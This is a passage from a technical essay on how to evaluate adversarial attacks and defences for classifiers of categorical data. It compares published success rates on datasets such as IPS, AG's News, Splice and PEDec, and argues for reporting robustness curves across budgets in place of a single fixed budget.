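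The label-only attacks also succeeded far more often than the attacks that see confidences, but they had an easier task because nothing limited the number of words their random start could replace. TextFooler, by contrast, spends part of its queries ranking the words before it replaces any. If the test had allowed only ten changes per IMDB review, many of HLA's successes would have been failures. A success rate measured without a limit on changes therefore isn't comparable to one measured at five changes per record.

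The average percentage of words changed needs the same caution as the average number of queries. TextFooler's 3.1% covers only the 40% of reviews it flipped, which were probably the easiest. Guo and colleagues leave an attack out of their comparison of text quality if its success rate is more than 20 points below the others.

Even the ranking of the two older attacks depends on the query limit. With 50 queries on the short reviews, TextBugger succeeds 32.6% of the time, compared with 13.7% for TextFooler. With 150 queries, TextFooler leads by 73.2% to 63.3%. This fits the Yelp-5 results of Bao and colleagues, where TextFooler had the higher success rate but used seven times as many queries.

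### What repeated runs measure

Xu and colleagues ran each test five times and reported 95% confidence intervals. On IPS with five changes, GA scored 91.15 ± 0.11 and PCAA scored 96.63 ± 0.12. These narrow intervals cover only what varied between the runs.

PCAA uses random noise and random draws, so its results can differ between runs on the same records. The paper describes no random step in SA or GA and does not say what produced their intervals. Choosing new test records for each run is probably not the cause, because it would have produced wider intervals. For a success rate of 91%, the margin from sampling alone is 1.8 points either way with 1,000 records, and 0.25 points even with all 48,500 test records. The runs most likely attacked the same records and the same trained classifier. If so, the intervals show how repeatable the attack is, but not how the result would change with new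 records or with an LSTM trained from a different random start.

When two attacks are run on the same records, the uncertainty that matters is in the difference between their success rates. PCAA's lead over GA on IPS was 5.5 points. If the team attacked 1,000 records, the margin of error on that lead is between 1.4 and 2.1 points, depending on how many records GA flipped and PCAA did not. The lead would then be too large to come from the choice of records, though readers can't tell this from the published intervals. Bao and colleagues give no intervals. On PEDec, FEAT's 3-point lead over FSGS would be convincing if they used the full test set of about 6,200 programs, but much less so if they used a few hundred.

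### The same test in two papers

The success rates reported by Bao and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues are not directly comparable, even though both tested an LSTM on IPS with a budget of five changes. FSGS succeeded on 80% of records in Bao and colleagues' test, while GA succeeded on 91.15% in Xu and colleagues' test. Both attacks are greedy, but FSGS searches more widely because it reconsiders the unchanged features in every round, while GA ranks them only once. A wider greedy search can do worse on a particular record, but it is unlikely to do 11 points worse overall under the same conditions.

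The most obvious explanation is that the teams attacked different classifiers. Each trained its own LSTM, and two LSTMs can rely on different events. Guo and colleagues show how much the target can matter. With 400 queries per IMDB review, TextFooler succeeded on 40% of reviews against BERT and 77% against a CNN, although those two models differ more than two LSTMs would. Bao and colleagues report 92% clean accuracy for their LSTM, but Xu and colleagues give no figure for theirs on IPS.

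The time limit may explain part or all of the gap. FSGS made about 270 queries a second on IPS, so it could make about 270,000 in the 1,000 seconds allowed. Its query-count formula gives about 143,000 queries for three rounds and 293,000 for four, so on difficult records FSGS would have run out of time before completing its fourth change. GA had no such limit and finished in 43 seconds on average. With three changes, GA's success rate was 79.4%, almost the same as that of FSGS, although this may be a coincidence. If the 136-second average for FSGS includes failed attacks, at most 14% of records can have reached the limit, which would be enough to account for the 11-point gap.

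Different ways of counting explain much less of the gap. If Bao and colleagues counted only correctly classified records, an 80% success rate corresponds to wrong answers on 81.6% of all records, which closes the gap by less than two points. Random variation in which records were chosen could add a few points if the samples were small. The code may also differ from the published descriptions, for example by trying only some of the 1,103 event types, and neither paper reports a figure that rules this out.

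A third result shows that experiments with the same description can still differ greatly. Orsini and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FEAT, attacked an LSTM on IPS data with up to five changes and a limit of 60 seconds, and its accuracy collapsed completely. But that LSTM was DeepLog, for which five changes rewrite half of the input and any wrong prediction of the next event counts as a successful attack.

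The tables are therefore not enough to determine whether PCAA is stronger than FEAT. Their success rates on IPS, 96.6% and 92%, differ by less than those of the two greedy attacks, and the greedy attack whose search should make it stronger has the lower success rate. Comparing each attack's lead over the greedy attack in its own paper does not help either, because FSGS may have run out of time and GA did not.

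Comparisons within one table are more reliable. On Bao and colleagues' IPS classifier, FEAT found more adversarial examples than OMPGS and GradAttack with the same access, fewer queries and less time, and the average times of all three were far below the time limit. FEAT's advantage over FSGS holds for a tester with 1,000 seconds per record. On Xu and colleagues' classifiers, PCAA found more adversarial examples than GGA with the same access to gradients, but on Splice it took about 90 times as long at a budget of two. Xu and colleagues did not test whether GGA would find as many if it spent that time on more features or on restarts.

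## Checks that show whether an attack was strong enough

Comparing attacks shows which one found the most adversarial examples, but not how many they all missed. A tester can still catch some weak attacks without knowing that number, because some results are impossible with a thorough search. For example, if an attack changes fewer of the model's predictions with a budget of eight changes than with six, the search with eight missed some adversarial examples, since the larger budget also allows everything the smaller one does.

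In 2019, Carlini and colleagues collected checks for whether an attack was strong enough, mainly for people testing defences of image classifiers. Each item on their list would have exposed a flaw in several tests they knew of. They call the list neither necessary nor sufficient, since a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not pass them all. The checks need adapting for categorical data.

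### A larger budget should not lower the success rate

Every record within six changes of the original is also within eight, so the share of inputs with an adversarial example cannot fall as the budget grows. If an attack's success rate falls, that suggests the attack missed examples it could have found. In the main results of Xu and colleagues, the success rate of every completed attack rises with each added change. In those of Bao and colleagues, however, raising the budget from six to eight changes on Yelp-5 lowered the success rate of FSGS from 97% to 95% and that of TextFooler from 88% to 86%.

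The two tests may simply have used different reviews. If each used a separate random sample of 1,000 reviews, chance could easily produce a two-point fall for TextFooler, where the margin of error is 2.9 points, but would seldom produce one for FSGS, where it is 1.7 points. Test conditions probably differed in other ways too. On IPS, FSGS made about 270 queries a second in the test with five changes and about 1,250 a second in the test with six.

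Another possibility is that FSGS uses its whole budget, and a later change reverses an earlier flip. Because Yelp-5 has five classes, one change can raise the confidence of both a wrong class and the correct one. After six changes, a wrong class might have a confidence of 0.40 and the correct class 0.35. A seventh change could raise them to 0.42 and 0.45, restoring the correct prediction. This would turn a success into a failure only if the code scored the final record and ignored earlier flips. Bao and colleagues count the rounds "required to reach successful attack", which suggests that FSGS stops at the first flip. In that case its first six rounds would be the same with either budget, and different reviews, classifiers or code would be the more likely cause.

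FEAT, their own attack, also fails the check in places. With the exploration parameter α at 0, its success rate on EHR fell from 89% with four changes to 84% with six. The EHR test set has about 1,460 patients, and two separate samples of that size would rarely differ by five points by chance. The budget can determine how many changes FEAT makes before it ranks the features again, so with six changes it may take a different path and miss adversarial examples that it found with four.

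A tester can keep the success rate from falling as the budget grows by also running the attack at every smaller budget and keeping all successes. If the two EHR tests used the same patients and classifier, FEAT's success rate with six changes is at least 89%.

### An unlimited budget should defeat nearly any classifier

An attack that may change every part of an input can turn it into an example of another class. For a loan application, it could copy all three fields from an application that the classifier rejects. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect any attack to reach 100% success when its changes are unlimited, and treat a lower figure as a sign that the tester has applied the attack incorrectly.

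The check needs an exception when the allowed changes are narrow. If a film review may change only through synonyms, or a loan applicant cannot alter the field on which the classifier relies, some inputs may be impossible to flip with any number of changes. The label-only attacks of Guo and colleagues had no limit on the number of words they replaced, yet flipped only 87.3% of IMDB reviews with 400 queries. Perhaps no combination of synonyms could flip the remaining reviews, or the attacks needed more queries. The exception does not apply to an attack on IPS that may use any event in any position. Neither main comparison reports a test without a limit on changes.

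A related check, which works at ordinary budgets, is to find the nearest record that the classifier puts in another class and count the fields that differ. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about a standard set of handwritten digits, where the typical image lies within a known distance of an image of a different digit, so no classifier can be robust beyond that distance. For categorical data, suppose the classifier predicts "will repay" for an employed tenant who wants a car loan and "will default" for an employed lodger who wants a business loan. Changing two fields is enough to change the first prediction, so an attack that fails on that application with a budget of two has missed a solution already in the dataset. The check is most useful for short records, because two gene fragments of 60 nucleotides probably differ in dozens of positions, far more than the budgets used on Splice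 allow.

### Access to gradients should not hurt

White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box attacks, because an attacker with access to gradients can always ignore them. If a black-box attack does better on images, Carlini and colleagues consider this strong evidence of gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the classifier's gradients are misleading or useless for finding them.

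On PEDec, the black-box attack FSGS succeeded on 88% of programs and the white-box attack OMPGS on only 80%. FEAT-B, which also works without gradients, reached 87%. The time limit explains little of this gap. If OMPGS tried ten candidates per round, it would have had time for about twelve rounds in 1,000 seconds, whereas FSGS had time for about five. More likely, OMPGS did worse because it tests only the candidates with the largest gradients, while FSGS tests all of them.

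Bao and colleagues found that the average sensitivity of PEDec's features is nearly uniform, but the averages may hide large differences between programs. If every signature were equally useful on every program, OMPGS would lose nothing by testing only a few. Instead, a few signatures may matter on each program, and selecting by gradient may often miss them.

In categorical tests, attacks that choose features by loss often succeed more than those that choose by gradient. When Xu and colleagues allowed one change, the loss-based attacks had higher success rates on all three datasets, by 9 to 25 percentage points. None of these classifiers had a defence that might mask gradients, so the more likely cause is that gradients poorly predict the effect of a full change of category.

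For categorical data, the fairer check compares the best white-box result with the best black-box result. PEDec passes, because FEAT reached 91%. Comparing individual programs would be more informative, because the averages don't show whether FSGS flipped all or none of the 9% of programs that FEAT missed. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to examine the inputs that only the black-box attack flips and find out why the white-box attack missed them.

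### Trying every single change sets the ceiling

With a budget of one, there are often few enough candidates to try them all. If this search finds no successful attack on an input, no other valid attack can succeed on it at that budget. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, SA should therefore have the highest possible success rate at a budget of one. But PCAA had a higher rate on AG's News (46.31% versus 41.22%) and a slightly higher one on IPS, though not on Splice.

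This is probably because SA keeps only the change with the highest loss. In the earlier three-class example, the candidate with the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80) did not change the prediction, but the other candidate did. SA would return the first and fail, whereas PCAA could succeed by drawing the second, because any successful draw counts.

The losses show which of SA's failures are in doubt. A wrong class can win only if the correct class has at most half of the confidence, which means a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The correct class can win with barely more than 1/K of the confidence, where K is the number of classes, so its loss can approach ln K. This gives three cases at a budget of one:

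- If the highest loss is below 0.69, no single change flips the answer.
- If it is above ln K, the change with the highest loss flips the answer.
- If it lies between the two, the tester has to check the predicted classes.

The uncertain range runs from 0.69 to 1.10 with three classes and from 0.69 to 1.39 with four. There is no such range with two classes. AG's News has four classes and shows the largest gap, which fits this explanation, although three datasets are too few to confirm it. Different samples of articles or an error in the code could also have contributed to the gap.

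SA could avoid the problem without any extra queries by counting a success whenever the model misclassifies a record it tries. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on image classifiers, similarly keeps the best altered image found within the query limit, whereas many software libraries return the image from the last step, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Evaluators*.

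An attack can search for changes that lower the model's confidence in the correct class or raise its confidence in a particular wrong class. Carlini and colleagues note that these two goals can lead to different results, and they recommend trying both. For an urgent IPS record, a tester could run one search towards "intermediate" and another towards "common", then count a success if either changes the predicted class.

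### More searching and planted weaknesses

A search has probably run long enough if doubling its effort finds no more adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of gradient steps. For a categorical attack, a tester could double the query limit, the number of features the attack considers or the number of records it draws. TextFooler failed this check on short film reviews, where its success rate rose more than fivefold when Guo and colleagues tripled the query limit.

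Random search is a cruder check. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random alterations on about a hundred inputs. If any of them flips an answer that the main attack could not, the main attack needs to be improved. On Splice with two changes, the tester could try all 28,560 candidates. On IPS, 200,000 random draws would cover less than 0.1% of the candidates. Those draws would almost certainly find a flip if one candidate in 10,000 works, but would have less than one chance in a thousand if only one candidate does.

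A tester can also run the attack on a classifier deliberately built with a known weakness, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. For example, the tester could train a loan classifier to reject applications that combine "lodger" with "business" but accept those with only one of these values. The tester would then know which pair of changes the attack should find.

Jung and Szyller plant examples in the training data for a slightly different purpose. They choose training images that a reference model places near the boundary between two classes, and replace each correct label with the model's second choice. After training, they search for a small change to each image that makes the classifier predict the original class. On one image classifier trained to resist attacks, the search succeeded for 91.10% of the planted images that the classifier had learned to give the new label. An ordinary attack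 with the same budget succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images.

The experiment shows that an average success rate can hide a group of inputs that are much easier to attack. This gap does not mean that the ordinary attack missed more than half of the adversarial examples, because the planted images were chosen to be easy to move across a boundary, and nearby images with the original label probably pull them back toward that label.

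### Combining attacks

An input is not robust if even one attack flips it, so a tester gets the tightest estimate of robustness by counting every input that at least one attack flips. Suppose a classifier gets 100 loan applications right. One attack flips 40 of them, and another flips 35, including 15 that the first missed. The first attack alone has a success rate of 40%, but together they reach 55%, so the share that may still be robust falls from 60% to 45%.

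A weaker method takes the best average at each budget. Applied to the results of Xu and colleagues, it gives these success rates in per cent:

| Dataset | 1 change | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 67.6 (PCAA) | 81.2 (SA) | 88.4 (PCAA) | 93.7 (PCAA) | 96.6 (PCAA) |
| AG's News | 46.3 (PCAA) | 67.4 (SA) | 76.7 (PCAA) | 84.7 (PCAA) | 90.2 (PCAA) |
| Splice | 72.1 (SA, GA) | 79.3 (PCAA) | 86.6 (SA) | 90.3 (PCAA) | 92.9 (PCAA) |

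On every dataset, the best attack depends on the budget, but choosing the best one for each dataset and budget raises PCAA's success rate by at most 0.7 percentage points. Trying every attack on each record, and counting a success if any of them works, might add much more. On IPS with two changes, SA failed on 18.8% of records and PCAA on 19.5%. Together they would succeed on between 81.2% and 100% of records, depending on how much their failures overlap, which Xu and colleagues do not report.

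Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, used the best-average method on a much larger scale. They split known attacks into interchangeable components, such as the loss function, the method for ranking features and the rule for choosing each step. They recombined these into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, and ran them on seven datasets, four of which contain phishing, network or malware data instead of images. For each budget, they took the lowest accuracy that any attack caused. These values form a curve called the lower envelope of accuracy, and they ranked each attack by the area between its curve and the envelope.

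No attack was best everywhere. In a separate comparison on handwritten digits, the team measured how much of the budget each attack needed to push accuracy below 1%. JSMA, a well-known attack that changes few features, ranked about thirtieth among the 192 attacks of its type. The best new attack needed 41% less of the budget. Rankings could also change sharply when the classifier had a defence. In one test on the digits, the ten best attacks on an ordinary classifier had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. An attack chosen because it works well on an undefended classifier may therefore be one of the weakest against the defended version.

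Sheatsley and colleagues found that starting an attack from a random alteration often helped, but it performed badly when the budget counted changed features, because the random start used up most of the budget. A categorical attack that restarts from random records should therefore change only one or two features at the start. Their other results apply only partly to categorical data, because they did not require the altered network and malware records to be valid.

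In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine attacks by recording, for each image, the smallest alteration with which any attack in a pool changes the classifier's prediction. If one attack needs three changes and another needs two, they record two. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they also built smaller combinations, giving extra queries to whichever attack improved the estimate most per query. They chose the combinations on 17 image classifiers and tested them on 13 others.

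For budgets that limit the number of changes, the combination of attacks with 12,000 queries caused between 98.1% and 99.8% of the whole pool's drop in accuracy, summed over all budgets, on the 13 new classifiers. About 70% of the queries went to one attack, σ-zero, which ran from several starting points and towards several wrong classes. Varying one good attack may therefore help as much as adding different ones. σ-zero relies on gradual changes to pixel values, so it cannot run on categorical data without modification.

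Software errors are another reason to use more than one attack. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks and scored each against the combined result of all of them. One widely used attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another on the same images. They trace such differences to details like the loss function and the number of restarts. A tester who used only the weaker version could easily mistake a vulnerable classifier for a robust one.

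Even in a large pool, all the attacks may miss the same inputs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, lists eight assumptions that studies rely on without testing. It ranks the assumption that withstanding a fixed set of attacks represents safety as the most consequential. Adding similar attacks helps little. At a budget of two, GA, SA and FSGS all miss the only pair of changes that succeeds on the loan application, so combining them doesn't help there.

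## What a single fixed budget hides

Suppose a tester runs several strong attacks with a budget of five changes, and the classifier still gets 40% of the test inputs right. The tester might call the classifier "robust at ε = 5" on 40% of inputs. Even if the attacks missed nothing, very different classifiers would fit that description. The other 60% of inputs may all fail after one change, or they may all need five. The 40% it got right may withstand 15 changes or fail at the sixth. A change to the classifier's most important field also uses as much of the budget as a change to one that hardly matters.

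### Where the failures fall

Xu and colleagues ran PCAA at every budget from one to five changes, so subtracting each success rate from the next gives the share of records that first failed at the larger budget. This assumes that they attacked the same records at every budget, and that no record failed at a smaller budget but survived a larger one.

| Dataset | 1 change or none | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | more than 5 |
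|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 68% | 13% | 8% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| AG's News | 46% | 21% | 9% | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| Splice | 72% | 7% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 7% |

With five changes, the attack success rates are 97%, 90% and 93%, so the three classifiers look about equally weak, but a single change was enough for 72% of the gene fragments and only 46% of the AG's News articles. If that 46% includes the 8.7% of articles that the classifier got wrong before any attack, only 38% needed exactly one change.

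The last column has the opposite problem, because it counts a record that fails at six changes the same as one that never fails. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found a hint that this matters. The error curves of two image classifiers bend at about the size of change they were trained to withstand, which could mean that training protected many inputs against changes of that size but not against slightly larger ones.

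If an attack log records the highest confidence in a wrong class that the attack reached, that value may suggest which surviving records are closer to failing, but it is a poor guide to the number of changes still needed. A record that reached 0.49 looks closer to failing than one that stayed at 0.05. In the loan example, though, greedy search stops at 0.45 after two changes, while a different pair of changes reaches 0.70.

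### Five events of 20, or 14 signatures of 5,000

The budgets in the main tests are very different shares of the record:

| Dataset | Budget | Features | Share of the record | Altered records within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 5 | 20 | 25% | about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Splice | 5 | 60 | 8.3% | about 5.7 × 10⁹ |
| PEDec | 14 | 5,000 | 0.28% | about 7 × 10⁴⁰ |

As a percentage of the record, the PEDec budget is the strictest of the three, but it permits by far the most altered records. Using the same percentage for all three datasets would not make the tests equal either, because a quarter of a PEDec record is 1,250 signatures and 0.28% of an IPS record is less than one event.

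The share of a record that a fixed budget covers can also vary within a dataset. If each change to an EHR record alters one visit, a budget of six covers every visit for some patients and 3% of visits for others. A success rate averaged over all patients then mixes almost unlimited attacks with very restricted ones. Reporting the rate separately for patients with few visits and patients with many would show how much of it comes from the first group.

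Risse and colleagues suggest judging a budget by how far apart the classes are. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest two images from different classes were 0.88 apart for handwritten digits and 0.07 apart for German traffic signs. A budget of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for the digits, but no classifier could be both accurate and robust at that budget on all the traffic signs.

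A tester can do the same with categories by counting the features on which two records differ. Suppose an "urgent" IPS record and a "common" one differ in four events. Copying two of those events from one record into the other gives a record two changes away from both originals. A classifier robust on both originals at a budget of two would have to label this record both "urgent" and "common". No defence can therefore be perfectly robust when the budget is at least half the smallest distance between records of different classes. Neither main comparison reports these distances, so it is unclear whether a budget of five events out of 20 is modest or extreme.

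### Changes that count the same

A budget that counts changed features works best when the features matter about equally, as the signatures in PEDec seem to. On IPS, feature 19 has an average sensitivity above 0.5 and every other feature is below 0.2, so matching it would take at least three other changes if their effects added up. An attacker who can change any one feature, including feature 19, could therefore be harder to withstand than one who can change two features but not feature 19. A tester can check for this by listing the features that successful attacks changed most often, then rerunning the attack without the top one.

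A single budget is even harder to set for tables that mix numbers with categories. Counting changed features treats a one-pound rise in income the same as a tripling of it. With Euclidean distance, as He and colleagues describe, a budget allows either very few category changes or disproportionately large numerical ones. Separate limits for numerical and categorical features would avoid this trade-off, but the tester would then have to justify two budgets. Another option is to weight each change by the money or effort it requires from the attacker.

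The unit of the budget can affect rankings as much as its size. Scionis and colleagues compared 20 image classifiers under several kinds of limit. The classifier that ranked first when the attack could change every pixel slightly ranked thirteenth when the limit was on the number of pixels changed. Developers had trained the top classifier under that second limit to resist changes to a few pixels, and it ranked eighteenth against slight changes to every pixel.

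### How authors justify their budgets

Xu and colleagues limit the number of changes to keep them "un-noticeable", and note that earlier work did the same. They also argue that a count suits categorical data because, for example, only a few nucleotides mutate in a gene. These are reasons to count changes, but they don't explain why the limit should be five. An experiment would be needed to find out whether an analyst would notice five false events among 20. On Splice, five changes alter one nucleotide in twelve, and the paper gives no mutation rate to compare this with.

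Bao and colleagues call their budgets "suitable" and give no further reason for choosing them. The choice made a large difference on PEDec, where FEAT succeeded on 75% of programs with 10 changes, 87% with 12 and 91% with 14. FEAT ranked first with 14 changes, but they rank it second with a larger budget.

*FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud detectors, is more explicit about what its budget means. Each feature may move by at most 0.1 after rescaling, and the paper describes this as a first stress test, not a complete model of what an attack would cost a fraudster. The same limit had very different effects across four datasets. The benchmark scores detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most frauds with few false alarms. On one dataset the score fell by 12.5%, from 0.683 to 0.598, and on another by 99.1%, from 0.626 to 0.005. The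 smaller fall is uncertain because scores varied widely between runs, but this variation can't explain such a large difference between the datasets.

Of 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues reviewed from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, twelve reported results for a single budget, five for a few budgets, and only five examined the whole range. On tabular data, the budget can matter more than how long the attack runs. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), changing the budget drastically altered the measured robustness of ordinary tabular models, while extra steps in the gradient part of the attack had little effect.

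### Attack rankings that reverse

The budget can also affect which attack looks stronger. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the relative strength of two attacks, GA (loss ranking, greedy search) and GSA (gradient ranking, all combinations), reverses on two of the three datasets as the budget grows.

On IPS, GA leads 66.11% to 41.53% with one change but trails 71.32% to 75.47% with two. On AG's News, GA still leads with two changes, 60.71% to 59.21%, but trails with three, 66.33% to 67.79%. On Splice, GA stays ahead up to five changes, but its lead shrinks from 10.4 points to 1.2.

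SA helps explain the reversals because it selects features the way GA does and searches the way GSA does. Its lead over GA is therefore the gain from trying all combinations, and its lead over GSA is the loss from selecting features by gradient. GSA overtakes GA when the gain exceeds the loss.

| Dataset | Changes | Gain from combinations (SA − GA) | Loss from gradient selection (SA − GSA) | GSA's lead over GA |
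|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 1 | 0.0 | 24.6 | −24.6 |
| | 2 | 9.9 | 5.8 | +4.2 |
| AG's News | 1 | 0.0 | 8.8 | −8.8 |
| | 2 | 6.7 | 8.2 | −1.5 |
| | 3 | 9.5 | 8.1 | +1.5 |
| | 4 | 8.6 | 3.9 | +4.8 |
| Splice | 1 | 0.0 | 10.4 | −10.4 |
| | 3 | 8.4 | 13.8 | −5.4 |
| | 5 | 8.8 | 10.1 | −1.2 |

With one change there are no combinations to try, so GSA has only the disadvantage of selecting features by gradient. On IPS, selecting by gradient loses 24.6 points with one change but only 5.8 with two, probably because an attack that selects two features is more likely to include the dominant one, even with a poor ranking. On Splice, it loses at least ten points at every budget, which is more than trying combinations ever gains.

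The swing on IPS is almost 29 points, too large to be sampling error. On AG's News, the two attacks are only 1.5 points apart on either side of the crossing, so with a small sample they could have switched order one budget earlier or later.

A small budget can also make an attack look much weaker than one it would match with a slightly larger budget. In Bao and colleagues' tests on IPS, FEAT-B succeeded on 74% of records and GradAttack on 59% when each could make five changes. With six changes, both succeeded on 75%. GradAttack needs more changes than the other attacks, so a tight budget puts it at a large disadvantage.

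### Two defended models whose curves cross

The following numbers are invented. Two teams defend a classifier of event logs in different ways, and each defended model classifies 900 of 1,000 test records correctly before any attack. For each model and each record, a tester then finds the fewest changes that cause a wrong answer.

| Fewest changes needed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (already wrong) | 100 | 100 |
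| 1 | 50 | 250 |
| 2 | 70 | 110 |
| 3 | 180 | 60 |
| 4 | 250 | 40 |
| 5 | 200 | 40 |
| more than 5 | 150 | 400 |

The share of records that need more changes than the budget allows is the adversarial accuracy at that budget:

| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 85% | 78% | 60% | 35% | 15% |
| Model B | 90% | 65% | 54% | 48% | 44% | 40% |

Model A leads by 24 points at a budget of two, but model B leads by 25 at a budget of five. Each team could therefore publish a truthful comparison showing that its own defence is far better. Model A protects better against an intruder who can forge one or two events. Model B loses more than a quarter of its correct answers to a single forged event, but it still answers correctly on 400 records when an intruder can forge five.

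The ranking of real defences also changes with the budget. Risse and colleagues compared four image classifiers, each made more robust by a different training method. The one that used ordinary adversarial training had the lowest error under attack at the smallest budget, 38%, but the highest at a budget eight times as large, 92%, when the best classifier had 73%. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 defended classifiers of small images at ten budgets, and 17 of the classifiers moved by at least five places.

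Risse and colleagues also proved that testing two classifiers at a few budgets can't rule out a reversed ranking at other budgets. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset with two classifiers such that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and less robust at every budget on the second. In the proof, the inputs are points on a line, and each classifier splits the line at a different place. Points near one split can be far from the other, so each classifier's failures can be set almost independently.

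With categorical data, a budget is a whole number of changes, so there is nothing to measure between neighbouring budgets. The complete curve for an IPS record has 21 points, from no changes to 20. A tester who reports results for every budget from one to five has described all of the curve between those budgets.

### The fewest changes for each input

Plotting the whole curve is an old recommendation. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed it as a replacement for results at a single size of change. The curve needs just one number per input: d, the fewest changes with which any attack made the classifier give a wrong answer. Adversarial accuracy at budget ε is then

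ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d > ε) / (number of all inputs)

A small invented test illustrates the calculation. Two attacks ran on five records with a budget of five changes, and the log lists the number of changes in each successful result.

| Record | Correct before the attack | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | yes | 4 | 3 | 3 |
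| 4 | yes | failed | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | yes | failed | failed | more than 5 |

Four of the five records have d above 0, so clean accuracy is 80%. The curve falls to 60% at one change, stays there at two, drops to 40% at three and four, and reaches 20% at five. Record 5 stays in the data as "more than 5". Leaving it out would make the classifier look weaker, and recording it as 5 would count a failed attack as a success.

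The value of d is the number of features that differ between the original and final records. It can be smaller than the number of steps in the attack's log if the attack changed one feature twice. An attack such as SA, which keeps the record with the highest loss, may also change more features than necessary. A tester can run such an attack at each budget in turn and record the smallest budget at which it succeeds. Alternatively, the tester can undo a successful record's changes one at a time, keeping each restored value if the model's answer stays wrong. This takes only a few extra queries per record and can lower d but not raise it.

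Even then, d is an upper bound on the true number. A successful attack with four changes shows that four are enough, but three different changes might have worked. The true curve therefore lies on or below the measured one at every budget, and more searching can only lower the measured curve.

Scionis and colleagues use this one-sidedness to save time when they compare defences. They attack a new defence with 4,000 queries per image and compare its curve with that of an established defence after 12,000. If the new curve is already lower everywhere, they reject the new defence, because further queries can't raise its curve. The rule is sound for deciding which defence scores higher on their benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the new defence is weaker, since a better attack might lower the established defence's curve further.

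### Medians and areas

A median or an average reduces the curve back to one number that is easy to compare. The median is the number of changes needed to defeat half of the correctly classified inputs. In the invented comparison, it is four for both models, because the 450th of model A's 900 records needs four changes, and so does the 450th of model B's. Someone who saw only the medians would think the two defences equal. One practical advantage of the median is that it doesn't depend on how many changes the surviving inputs would need, as long as the attack defeats more than half of the inputs.

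The area under the curve uses all the budgets up to a maximum K. When the budget is a count of changes, the area is the sum of the adversarial accuracies at budgets 0 to K − 1. It also equals the average of d over all inputs, with every value above K replaced by K. In the small log, with K = 5, the sum is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.8, and the average of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 5 is also 2.8.

Up to five changes, model A has an area of 3.48 and model B has 3.01, so model A ranks higher. If all of model A's remaining records fail at the sixth change and none of model B's do, the areas up to seven changes are 3.63 and 3.81, and model B ranks higher. Someone therefore still has to choose the budget at which the area ends. Scionis and colleagues end it at the budget where even the most robust classifier for each image has failed. This treats all the models alike but can give weight to changes much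 larger than any real attacker could make.

Averaging over budgets can also hide changes in which attack is stronger. On AG's News, GA's average success rate over budgets of one to four changes is 60.7% and GSA's is 59.7%, but GSA is the stronger attack at three and four changes.

An average also rises when inputs that were already safe become safer. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied this in image classifiers with certificates, which are usually scored by the average size of change that the proofs cover. They matched the best published average on a standard dataset with training methods that included discarding the hard images. The same can happen with counts. Among 1,000 records, raising d from 6 to 16 on 100 of them adds 1.0 to the average. Raising it from 1 to 2 on another 100 adds only 0.1, though the simplest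 attack defeats those records. Capping d at a realistic maximum reduces the problem.

Sun and colleagues also proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. If 80% of loan applicants repay, a model that always predicts "will repay" keeps 80% adversarial accuracy however many fields an attacker changes. Its curve is flat, and at large budgets it is higher than that of most real models. Reporting accuracy for each class would reveal the problem, because the model gets every defaulter wrong.

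Ranking attacks by the budget they need to reach a fixed accuracy can also mislead. Sheatsley and colleagues ranked 192 attacks on handwritten digits by the budget each needed to push accuracy below 1%. Two well-known attacks, DeepFool and FAB, lowered accuracy almost at once with tiny changes but never got it below 1%. The team therefore recorded their budgets as infinite, which put them in 136th and 137th place, behind attacks that needed much larger changes. This was one reason the team preferred to compare whole curves.

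### When one budget is enough

Testing a single budget takes less computation than testing several. SA, for example, was too slow to run on IPS with more than two changes. Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on images, at ten budgets per model to approximate each model's curve. But using a single budget saves no computation when an attack adds one change at a time and stops at the first success. One run with a budget of five already contains the results for budgets of one to four, and the tester only has to record them.

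A shared budget also makes results comparable. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, uses one budget for each kind of limit, so it can rank a new defence without retesting the others. If the organisers set the budget in advance, teams cannot choose one to suit their results. The ranking may still depend on that budget, though not always. Scionis and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers under the most common limit for images and saw only one pair change order beyond the standard budget.

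The best reason for a fixed budget is a real limit on the attacker. If an intruder controls one machine, and that machine writes three of the 20 events in each log, the relevant budget is three changes to those three events. Results for five changes anywhere in the record wouldn't measure the risk from that intruder. A tester who knows of such a limit can report the result at that budget as the main one and also publish the value of d for each record, so that someone facing a different intruder can find the result for another budget.

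## Whether the changes are possible and what they cost

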